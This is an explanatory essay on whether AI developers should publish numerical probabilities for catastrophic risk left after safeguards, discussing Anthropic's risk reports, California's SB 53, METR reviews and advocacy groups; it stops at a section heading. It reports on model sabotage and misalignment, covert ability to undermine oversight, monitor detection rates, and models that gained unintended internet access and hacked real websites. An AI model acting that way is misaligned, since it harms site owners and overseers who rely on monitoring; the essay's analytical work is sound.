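# Should AI developers put numbers on the catastrophic risk that remains after safeguards?

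## Residual risk and the ways of stating it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards in use have taken effect. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that the European Union's AI Act uses the term in its rules for high-risk systems, which require providers to reduce the residual risk of each hazard to an acceptable level. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Their safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of what the models do inside the company, and security for the model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run a copy.

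Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, commits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to publishing a report every three to six months that assesses, for each threat, "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". Such reports nearly always describe the risk in words, and "very low but not negligible" is a typical description. Whether developers should publish probabilities instead depends partly on what those probabilities would refer to, which takes some care to define.

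Most safety standards define risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds a third element from a classic 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick, the scenario, which describes exactly what would happen.

### What counts as catastrophic

Catastrophic risk is the risk of the most severe harms, but companies and legislatures define it differently. Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilization of global systems. It gives no general figure and expressly distinguishes its usage from statutory definitions such as the one in California's SB 53. For novel chemical and biological weapons, its benchmark is events with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

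California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk with numerical thresholds. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the law, defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. The definition excludes harm from information that was already publicly accessible in much the same form. An earlier version of the bill set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to a committee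 analysis for the California State Assembly.

Each definition covers harms that the other leaves out. A chemical attack that killed 60 people with a model's help would be a catastrophe under California's definition but probably not under Anthropic's. Anthropic worries about automated research so fast that it upsets the balance of power between nations, which need not involve any single incident of the kinds on California's list. A "1% chance of catastrophe" would therefore be a different claim under each definition. California's figures concern only severity. The legislature, too, described likelihood in words, "foreseeable and material", and the same statute forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

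### One judgement in four forms

Take an invented case. A developer has studied the possibility that, over the next twelve months, somebody will use its models to carry out a chemical attack that kills more than 50 people. Its experts have examined the filters, the monitoring and the history of such attacks, and they put the chance at about 0.3%. Most of that, 0.29%, is the chance of an attack with around 200 deaths. The other 0.01% is the chance of one with around 20,000. The developer could publish this judgement in any of these forms:

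| Form | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|
| Verbal rating | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Level on a semi-quantitative scale | "Level 2 of 5", with a key that ties level 2 to 0.1–1% a year |
| Probability range | "Between 0.1% and 0.8% over the next twelve months, best estimate 0.3%" |
| Expected harm | "About 2.6 deaths over the next twelve months" |

A verbal rating describes a level of risk in words, without giving a probability. It can rank risks, but it doesn't show how large they are. In April 2026 Anthropic rated one risk as very low but higher than for its earlier models, so readers can't tell whether the risk rose by a tenth or tenfold. That August it raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that models act on goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model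 2"* (2026). The size of that increase is also unclear from the ratings.

A semi-quantitative scale keeps the ordered levels but gives each one a numerical range. The British government's National Risk Register does this on a grid of impact against likelihood, so officials can compare a pandemic with a cyberattack. In the invented case, a reader who sees "level 2" knows the chance to within a factor of ten.

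Expected harm is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over the outcomes. Here the sum is 0.0029 × 200 plus 0.0001 × 20,000, or 0.58 + 2 = 2.58 deaths. More than three quarters of the total comes from the attack that is 29 times less likely, so an analyst who looked only at the most likely scenario would miss most of the harm. But an activity that reliably killed two or three people a year in small accidents would have about the same expected harm, and hardly anyone would regulate it the same way. Perhaps for that reason, regulators who set limits on deaths use several pairs of likelihood and severity more often than a single expected value, according to Koessler and colleagues. They can plot the pairs as a curve, with the number of deaths on one axis and the frequency of events that deadly on the other.

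### What an estimate has to specify

A numerical estimate is a probability, a range of probabilities or an expected amount of harm for a stated event and period. A percentage means very little unless readers also know the event, its severity, the period, the models covered, whether the risk is marginal or absolute, and whose judgement it is.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put a danger from AI at more than 10%, but news outlets described that danger differently. In CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, the event is the death of everyone. A photo caption in The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) refers to AI killing "humans" within the next decade. Without "all", a single fatal accident would fit the description. "Could" is also ambiguous, because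 the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone is different from the chance that it does. Hubinger's figure was one person's view of AI in general, not an estimate of the residual risk from Anthropic's models, so it does not measure the same thing as the "low" in the company's reports.

Periods and units matter just as much. A constant annual risk of 0.3% comes to about 3% over a decade. American aviation guidance limits the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Comparing these limits requires knowing how many hours aircraft fly and how many plants operate. The natural unit for AI is less obvious. It could be a year, a model's time on the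 market, or a single conversation.

The models that a risk report needs to cover change quickly. Under Anthropic's policy, a report covers the models in public use on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. The August 2026 report had a coverage date of July 15, which the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic ...* notes was before the release of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's most capable model at the time was an unreleased one it called "Model 2". A probability in that report would have applied to Model 2 but not to Opus 5.

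Marginal risk is the risk one developer adds beyond what other developers' systems already pose, while absolute risk is the total, whoever else contributes to it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes absolute risk as the level the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The two can differ greatly. If five companies offer equally capable models with equally weak filters, an attacker whom one company turns away can go to another. Each company can then truthfully call its marginal risk close to zero, even though the absolute risk is high.

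It can also be unclear whose belief a published probability expresses. At Anthropic, internal specialists assess the risks and draft the report, and the chief executive and an officer responsible for the scaling policy make the final determination. A published 0.3% might be the specialists' median, the chief executive's own view, or a compromise that no one involved quite believes, and a reader would weigh each of these differently.

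### Measurements are not estimates of harm

Nearly all the numbers in developers' reports are measurements, such as a score on a benchmark (a standard test of ability), the share of dangerous requests missed by a classifier (an automatic filter that screens what goes into or comes out of a model), or a count of incidents. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran its contractors' conversations with models for eleven months without the filters meant to stop help with biological weapons. The company put the number of exchanges at 133 million, which measures exposure but not the probability that any of it led to harm.

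Estimating the remaining risk requires a risk model, which breaks a harmful scenario into steps and gives each a frequency, probability or severity. For a weapon, an analyst would estimate how many users want one, how many of those ask for something they could not have found elsewhere, get a correct answer, and have the materials and skill to use it, and how many deaths would follow. Touzet and colleagues describe a capability score as an input to a risk model, not its output. The steps may also depend on one another. If two filters each miss 1% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in 10,000 gets past both, but if they miss the same attacks, one in 100 does. Engineers call a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once a common-cause failure.

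Some figures look like estimates of harm but are incomplete. In its February report, Anthropic reasoned that if sabotage by AI models raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50%, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophes themselves. The arithmetic is correct, but the 50% is relative to a base probability that the report doesn't give. The increase would be one in 2,000 if the base were one in 1,000, and one in 20 if it were one in ten. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) goes further by giving a formula for the expected harm from misalignment, but it fills in the terms with words such as "low" and "very unlikely" instead of numbers.

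The limits that developers and regulators set divide in the same way. A risk threshold states the limit as a probability and severity of harm, like the one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold states it as something a model can do. One of Anthropic's is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Frontier developers have built their policies around capabilities because they are easier to test than risks. But Koessler and colleagues note that risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how able they are, and how well prepared society is. Using a capability threshold also doesn't avoid the question of how much risk is too much. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) observe in *Intolerable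 Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that such a threshold can contain a tolerance for risk that no one has stated.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Much of the disagreement over publishing numbers comes from an old ambiguity in the word "probability", which can mean an observed frequency or a degree of belief. If testers send 10,000 dangerous requests to a classifier and it misses 120, the observed frequency of misses on that test is 1.2%, and another team can repeat the test to check. A degree of belief is how confident a person is, given the evidence, that something is true or will happen. There is no record of thousands of comparable years in which to count AI catastrophes, so a probability for one has to be largely a degree of belief, even where measured frequencies feed into it.

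A degree of belief should still respond to evidence, however, and Bayesian statistics, the approach Touzet and colleagues recommend for rare events with little data, sets out how. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that a safeguard has a serious hidden flaw. The expert also believes that a team of testers would find such a flaw 80% of the time if it existed, and would never report one that did not exist. The team attacks the safeguard and finds nothing. Before the test, the probability that a flaw existed and the testers would miss it was 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the probability that there was no flaw was 0.9. The expert's new figure should therefore be 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.9), or about 2.2%. The expert has revised the figure without any accidents to count, and for a reason that others can inspect. They can also dispute it, for instance by arguing that the testers would have caught the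 flaw only 30% of the time, which would make the figure about 7%.

The test of a set of probability estimates is calibration, or how closely the estimates match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Anyone can check this for weather forecasts, but it is much harder to check for catastrophes, which safeguards are meant to keep rare.

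People who take "0.3%" as a frequency will ask for the data behind it, find none, and object to false precision, because the figure suggests more knowledge than the evidence supports. Those who take it as a degree of belief will instead ask what evidence the experts had and how accurate their past forecasts were. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes involve debatable assumptions and may produce only a very broad range of plausible values. A range such as "between 0.01% and 5%" is almost useless to someone looking for a measured rate. It is more informative as a report of belief, because it shows that the experts consider a 20% chance implausible and how little they know.

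## What developers' risk reports say, and the reasons they give

Anthropic has published several documents that end in an overall judgement of residual risk, so readers can follow its verdicts over time. The first was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented as practice for obligations that the company's scaling policy might impose later. It concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned autonomous actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, says the analysis took six months, drew on hundreds of people and ended in a 60-page report on nine pathways to catastrophe.

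Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) covers the situation in early summer and uses evidence up to August 20, so its conclusions were about ten weeks old when it was published. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version but showed them to an internal stress-testing team and to METR, an outside research group that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities.

### Ratings from October 2025 to August 2026

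In February 2026 Anthropic widened the exercise to rate four risks: that its own models would commit sabotage, that automated research would speed up technology enough to upset the balance of power, that individuals or small groups would use its models to obtain known chemical or biological weapons, and that better-funded teams would use them to develop new ones. In April it published an update on misalignment for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, and in August it issued another full report.

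| Date | Sabotage or misalignment | Automated research | Chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible | – | – |
| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible | Very low | Known weapons: very low but not negligible. Novel weapons: low, but with substantial uncertainty |
| April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models | – | – |
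| August 2026 | Low | Low | Low, but not negligible |

The February ratings don't rank the dangers by likelihood. Anthropic thought a catastrophe from novel weapons "highly unlikely", because someone would have to try to build such a weapon, succeed, and then release it. Yet it gave that danger the highest of the four ratings, "low". The damage could be far worse than that of COVID-19, and Anthropic admitted that it had not yet worked out in detail how AI was most likely to help. Readers can't tell how much each of these two factors contributed to the rating.

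Anthropic also changed its definition of sabotage between reports. In February, the definition included harm from innocent mistakes that a model made in high-stakes settings. In April, Anthropic excluded "honest mistakes" and intentional misuse, and counted only actions that were contrary to its models' constitution (the document of principles it trains them on) or otherwise plainly undesirable. A model that ruined an important safety experiment through a careless bug could have counted in February but not in April. Anthropic's rating of "very low, but higher than for previous models" is therefore not quite comparable with the February rating.

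Anthropic published its August report on the 14th, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic raised the misalignment rating to "low" in the report and, according to Axios, cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only through a large review of past records, which it began after similar trouble at OpenAI.

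Anthropic wrote that the arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", and that it had chosen "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had increased. The change therefore reflects a loss of confidence more than a higher best estimate. A forecaster using numbers could show this by moving from "about 0.1%, and at most 0.3%" to "about 0.1%, and at most 2%". Readers given a single word have to look for the explanation in a 186-page document. In the same document, Anthropic retroactively changed its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

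### From evidence to a rating

The February case on sabotage shows how Anthropic reached its verdicts before it had a formula. The case rested on four claims about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. First, experience with earlier models and with the training process gave little reason to expect dangerous goals. Second, tests of the model's behavior had found no sign of consistent dangerous goals. Third, the model was unlikely to be able to undermine those tests. Fourth, it could do little complicated reasoning without writing it out, where monitors could read it.

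Anthropic then examined eight pathways by which sabotage could set up a later catastrophe. It chose them as representative, reasoning that a strong case against each would give fairly high assurance about the overall risk. For each pathway, it graded how often a model would have to misbehave and how complicated the misbehavior would have to be. It also graded each obstacle as a "strong", "moderate" or "weak" mitigating factor.

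Anthropic rated the models' apparent lack of any tendency to act this way as a strong factor for three pathways and a moderate one for five. It rated monitoring as moderate for five, weak for three and strong for none. One pathway had only a moderate factor and a weak one against it. The summary table has no overall rating for any pathway, and Anthropic gives no rule for getting from a "moderate" and a "weak" factor to a "very low" risk. It warns that its assessments of most pathways depend on all its main lines of evidence, and that a substantial change in any one line could substantially increase the risk.

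Anthropic supported these grades of "moderate" and "weak" with many measurements. Its automated supervisor, a model that looks for misaligned actions by coding agents, caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks, 98% of 46 attacks in another set and all 37 in a third. For more than 90% of employees, it ran on at least a tenth of the code edits and commands. It flagged about 10,000 items a week, and after further filtering a researcher read about 20 transcripts. An analyst could also use such figures as inputs to a risk model, although Anthropic cautioned that it had not tested its monitors end to end.

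The rating for automated research depended on what the model couldn't do, which had become hard to show with tests. Anthropic would have ruled out the ability of an entry-level researcher if Claude Opus 4.6 had scored below 0.6 on one set of research tasks, but it scored 0.613. So the company also asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model, given better tools, was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months. None of them thought so.

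Anthropic was therefore already asking its staff to judge probabilities. But the question was about an ability rather than a harm, and the answers show only that all 16 staff put the chance below 50%. Someone who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%.

For sabotage, automated research and novel weapons, Anthropic added that its rating described both the marginal and the absolute risk. Both may have been tiny, but a phrase like "very low" can also cover two risks that differ by a factor of 100.

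Anthropic used these ratings to support its decision to continue developing and deploying AI. It wrote that, with the risk from each danger low, the benefits to society outweighed the risks. The benefits it listed included safety research, advice to policymakers and discounts for non-profits. It didn't estimate the total benefit or the total risk, so readers can't check how much worse the risks would have to be to change its conclusion.

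### The August 2026 formula

In August Anthropic gave the misalignment argument a mathematical form. It defined the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm, after mitigation, from misaligned computations in the assessed models, Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. A computation is misaligned if it influences the model's output, or plausibly could, and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution. Misalignment can therefore exist even if nobody can see it in what the model writes.

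Anthropic deals separately with misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose and with harm that comes through pathways outside its list of eight. It argues that both are low. The rest of the risk comes from misalignment that arises unintentionally in training and does harm through one of the eight pathways. Anthropic splits this into three kinds:

- Known misalignment is a kind that the company has reason to think exists, for example because it has seen instances.
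- Unknown pervasive misalignment is severe and would appear across a broad range of inputs, so Anthropic would expect training or testing to reveal it.
- Unknown context-dependent misalignment is also severe, but it would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss.

The contribution of each kind is a product of three factors, and the risk is the sum of the products:

Risk = sum, over the three kinds, of (probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of harm unmitigated)

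The last factor is what makes this a formula for residual risk. If monitoring and other safeguards would prevent nine tenths of the harm, the fraction unmitigated is one tenth. An analyst could put a number on every factor, and the result would be an expected harm of the sort defined earlier. Anthropic's own entries amount to this:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability of occurrence | Expected harm if it occurs | Fraction unmitigated |
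|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low (rated together with harm) | Low (rated together with probability) | Low |

Anthropic's reassurance rests on a different argument in each row. Known misalignment certainly occurs, so Anthropic argues that the kinds it has seen aren't catastrophic and that it would catch them. For pervasive misalignment, it relies almost entirely on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. It claims only that the harm would be "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it did, and Mowshowitz doubts even that, because undetected misalignment is probably uncontained too. Anthropic doesn't rate the expected harm. If that harm is very large, the size of this part of the total risk depends on whether "very unlikely" means one in 100 or one in a million.

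Anthropic is less confident that it would have noticed context-dependent misalignment. It relies partly on the argument that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe this way, which Anthropic thinks current models can't do.

The "low" ratings in the table also depend on one another, so they are not independent evidence of safety. Anthropic's central claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that the company relies on. A clean test result is good evidence that nothing is wrong if the models lack this ability, but much weaker evidence if they have it. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would also fail in that case.

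Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity. It is true by definition, and its usefulness depends on whether anyone can measure its terms. Mowshowitz also points out an inconsistency in Anthropic's ratings. Anthropic rated the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", so the overall risk had to be at least "low", because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. But Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low". This would be an addition error if the ratings were numbers, but it is hard to be sure with words because Anthropic has not strictly defined the boundary between "very low" and "low". Mowshowitz would have chosen "medium".

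This fits oddly with Anthropic's own description of its reports. In the February 24 entry on the web page where it records changes to its scaling policy, Anthropic (2026) promises Risk Reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The August formula specifies what an analyst would need to calculate and how, but Anthropic doesn't do the calculation, so it has not quantified the risk of misalignment in the ordinary sense of the word.

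Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a risk report to include the risk that remains for each danger after mitigation, an overall assessment, and an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks. None of these has to be a probability. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry repeatedly call for a "strong argument" that a catastrophe will not become significantly more likely, but they don't give a figure for "significantly."

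### A scenario with percentages

Anthropic did publish probabilities for one scenario, involving novel weapons, in August. It had argued in February that each of three steps was plausible but that the whole sequence was highly unlikely, and in the new report it kept this argument and added ranges. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the chance that a given threat actor makes a serious attempt at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon, deliberately or not, at 5–20% per decade.

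Multiplying the upper ends gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or one in 500 for each actor. Multiplying the lower ends gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000005, or one in 200,000. The overall estimates that Mowshowitz reports span a factor of 400, from one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, which is what these products would give for ten actors. One in 50 per decade is about 0.2% a year.

These are probabilities of a catastrophe, not estimates of the residual risk from Claude. The three factors cover the attempt, its success and the use of the weapon. No separate factor covers how much a Claude model would help, or how often Anthropic's filters would stop it from helping. A reader would need both to estimate how much of the overall risk remains because of Anthropic's models.

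The ranges changed the kind of criticism Anthropic received. Mowshowitz thought 1–10% was too low for the probability of an attempt if the actors included large nations that believed they could succeed, and that the figure for use was much too low given the history of accidental releases. Mowshowitz also objected to treating 0.2% a year as the high end when the whole scenario was so uncertain. Anthropic could answer each point with evidence about the step in question. The objection that misalignment risk is "medium" would be harder to answer, because neither side has said what "medium" means.

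To explain why biological weapons deserve priority, Anthropic also noted that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. The 1% is an illustration, not Anthropic's estimate. Its February report had quoted an International Monetary Fund projection of $28 trillion in lost output over 2020–25, and 1% of that is $280 billion.

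### METR's reviews

Outside reviewers have also used words rather than numbers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published in May 2026, examined Anthropic's "very low" risk rating for automated research. The models were already scoring at or near the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the rating rested mainly on the survey of 16 employees. METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, which leaves open whether the risk was higher.

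In October 2026 METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, though it attributed this more to the limits of the models' abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Some examples Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

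METR therefore agreed with Anthropic's rating but rejected much of Anthropic's argument for it. It is unclear how closely they agreed about the risk itself, because two groups can both choose "low" when one means a chance of one in 1,000 and the other means one in 50.

In its policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to judge whether a report contains enough information and how rigorous its analysis is, and to say where they disagree with its main claims and what would reduce the risk. It also expects them to comment on the overall level of risk, but doesn't ask for their own numerical estimate.

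### Other developers

OpenAI described its approach in November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company has introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Safety cases in some industries include a probability, but they don't have to. OpenAI says a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but this figure measures the safeguard's speed, not the risk that remains with it in place.

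The safety frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2025 explained in advance how each company would handle dangerous models, but none gave a probability that the company's models would cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind and Meta used capability thresholds. Google DeepMind relied on "critical capability levels", and Meta asked how much a model would help somebody carry out a catastrophic scenario. xAI set numerical limits, including that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted queries in a test, but this limits how often a safeguard fails, not the probability of harm.

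SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, compared the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on practice in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One of the most widespread gaps was the lack of a quantified risk tolerance, a numerical limit that a company sets on the risk it will accept. This may partly explain the shortage of numerical estimates, because a company needs one to check its risk against a limit of one in 10,000 a year but not against a limit of "low".

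### Numbers from individuals

People who work at these companies are more willing to state numbers when they speak for themselves. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things go very badly with AI at 25%. A year later Evan Hubinger put the danger that AI could kill all humans at more than 10%. Bowman and colleagues name Hubinger as one of the two internal reviewers of the pilot report, which describes the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible".

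That verdict is consistent with a forecast above 10%, because the two concern different events. Amodei's figure had no stated period and covered a broad class of bad outcomes from any developer's systems. Hubinger's was also about AI in general. Anthropic's reports cover the models the company has at a given date, with the safeguards then in place. Someone who expects a 10% chance of catastrophe over the next ten years, nearly all of it from future systems, can consistently call the risk from today's models very low.

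The two kinds of judgement are connected, though, because Anthropic assesses misalignment today partly by whether it could make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by corrupting the research meant to keep future models safe. Its February report gives the example of a 50% increase in the probability of catastrophe but does not state the base probability. If that probability were close to Hubinger's 10%, the increase would add about five percentage points. The residual risk then depends heavily on a probability that senior people at the company are willing to discuss in public but that the company leaves out of its reports.

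### The stated reasons for using words

Anthropic's clearest explanation for not giving a number is in its discussion of automated research. In the August report it wrote that the probabilities were difficult to assess and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". It said only that harm on the scale it feared was at least plausible once AI could do nearly all the work of research. Disagreement among the staff makes it hard to publish a single figure, but less hard to publish a range or each person's estimate, and Anthropic doesn't say why it did neither.

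In February Anthropic had given a more detailed reason, about known chemical and biological weapons. It had good evidence that its models did well on tests. In one trial, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and those who had help from Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, against 25% for those with only the internet. But Anthropic found it hard to work out from this how much the model would help a real attacker over a project lasting months. It didn't know enough about who the attackers would be or how skilled they were, and experts disagreed about how much hands-on experience matters. Its tests also used substitutes for the dangerous tasks, because it couldn't safely test the real ones.

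These reasons for uncertainty about the risk apply to a verbal rating as much as to a percentage. A company that can't tell how much its models help an attacker also can't easily tell whether the risk is "very low" or "low". In August, Anthropic changed its mind about which of those two ratings was right.

The other reasons concern particular parts of the analysis. Anthropic called novel weapons an inherently uncertain threat that is difficult to connect to tests of ability. It similarly described the possibility that its own progress speeds up other developers as "inherently difficult to quantify or analyze". Six months after its remark about novel weapons, it published percentage ranges for them anyway, so the difficulty evidently didn't rule out numbers, although it did make the range very wide.

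Anthropic has also been open about how much depends on personal judgement. When it released Claude Opus 4.6, it concluded that the model had not crossed a threshold it had set for automated research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Partly for that reason, it published a separate sabotage report on the model, in which it again rated the risk as "very low but not negligible".

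In its scaling policy, Anthropic gives a more general reason for preferring arguments, though it concerns a slightly different choice. Anthropic says that AI is developing too rapidly for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which safeguards will be enough. It therefore asks for a strong case for safety, which developers can make in different ways, and admits that they may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is. This explains why the policy has no fixed list of tests, but not why a finished case should end in a word, since an argument can also end in a probability. In the part of the policy that governs Risk Reports, Anthropic neither asks for a probability nor gives a reason for leaving one out.

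Anthropic already makes some estimates that it doesn't publish, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. In a footnote to its February report, the company says it decides which dangers to concentrate on sometimes by making "rough estimates" of the expected harm and sometimes by reasoning informally. The footnote doesn't include the estimates. They may be too crude to publish, or may cover only the danger in general and not the risk after safeguards, but Anthropic doesn't say.

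Anthropic's policy lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as reasons for removing material from a public report. A bare statement that the risk is about 0.1% a year would not help an attacker or reveal how Anthropic trains its models. But the list is not exhaustive, so the company could have other reasons for withholding a figure. Outsiders sometimes suspect that it fears the legal consequences of publishing one, but Anthropic has not given that as a reason.

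## The case for publishing probabilities

The most direct call for numbers came in April 2025, in a series of opinion pieces from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns that superhuman AI could cause human extinction. The pieces give their writers' views, not an agreed MIRI position. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that none provided for assigning any probabilities. They think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with today's understanding. They invited companies that consider the chance of disaster acceptably low "to quantify those beliefs where others can see and critique them".

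They want each company to estimate the total risk it creates, how reliable its safeguards are, how often its tests miss a danger, and how much residual risk it would accept. They also want it to explain how it reached each figure. They would settle for closed sessions with auditors and regulators who have the skill to spot inadequate estimates and the power to halt dangerous research.

The figures could be guesses. A company that can't list every route to catastrophe could still put the chance of catastrophe by an unanticipated route at 5%. Collman and colleagues argue that even a guess to the nearest power of ten is useful, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for different actions from a 2% or 0.2% chance. Their example is highly persuasive AI, which Anthropic left out of its commitments at the time because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. They say Anthropic needed a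 well-supported claim that the risk was below some percentage to justify leaving it out.

SaferAI, the non-profit that compared 12 companies' frameworks, argues in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that a company that sets a capability threshold is "picking an implicit quantitative risk tolerance", whether it realizes this or not. SaferAI also suspects that some developers estimate probabilities internally but keep them private because numbers seem unserious. Anthropic later mentioned its unpublished "rough estimates" of expected harm in a footnote, which fits the suspicion that some developers make internal estimates.

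In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave Anthropic related advice in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). A panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and a recommendation to "replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative and risk-tied ones". The institute complained that vague thresholds gave the public little chance to examine what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Its recommendation is about limits, not estimates, so Anthropic could follow it fully without publishing its own estimate of the risk.

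### Holding a company to its estimate

A published probability gives critics a specific claim to hold a developer to later. Suppose a developer puts the risk of sabotage at 0.1% a year in one report and 1% in the next. Readers can ask what it learned in between, and why it was so confident before. If the reports had said "very low" and then "low", the developer could answer that the two terms always meant nearly the same thing.

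Companies may object that people would attack any number they published. Collman and colleagues reply that this is partly the point of publishing one. A critic who thinks 0.1% is too low has to identify which step in the estimate is wrong, and the company then has to defend that step or change it. Legislatures also have an interest in this scrutiny. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in SaferAI's assessment of the 12 frameworks that new laws increasingly treat such frameworks as a way for outsiders to hold developers to account.

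However, critics can also challenge a rating given in words. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's "very low" rating for automated research, later updated the review, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines of the update. METR objected that Anthropic's staff survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and said METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR didn't need a probability to make these criticisms, but without one it couldn't say how far off the rating was.

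A serious weakness of the accountability argument is that catastrophes are too rare to show whether an estimate is accurate. Suppose a company puts its risk at 0.1% a year and a critic puts it at 2%. If the company is right, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 99%. If the critic is right, it is still about 82%. Such a record would therefore favor the company's figure by only 1.2 to 1, and a developer that had understated its risk by a factor of 20 would probably not be found out. Publishing a number would still make the company answerable for its reasoning, because critics could check the arithmetic and dispute the inputs.

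A number is also of little use if nothing depends on it. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) gave xAI 50% for expressing its risk tolerance as a numerical probability and severity. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each scored zero. Yet the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, criticized xAI for not specifying how crossing one of its numerical thresholds would lead to any safeguard. By July 2026 xAI had an F overall, and the institute described its thresholds as "effectively non-binding". The overall grades cover much more than risk tolerance, so they don't show that numbers are useless. But although xAI had gone further than its rivals in stating numbers, it had not become easier to hold to them.

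Collman and colleagues don't entirely follow their own advice either. They call the likelihood of an extinction-level disaster from frontier research "very high" but give no percentage.

### Comparing years and companies

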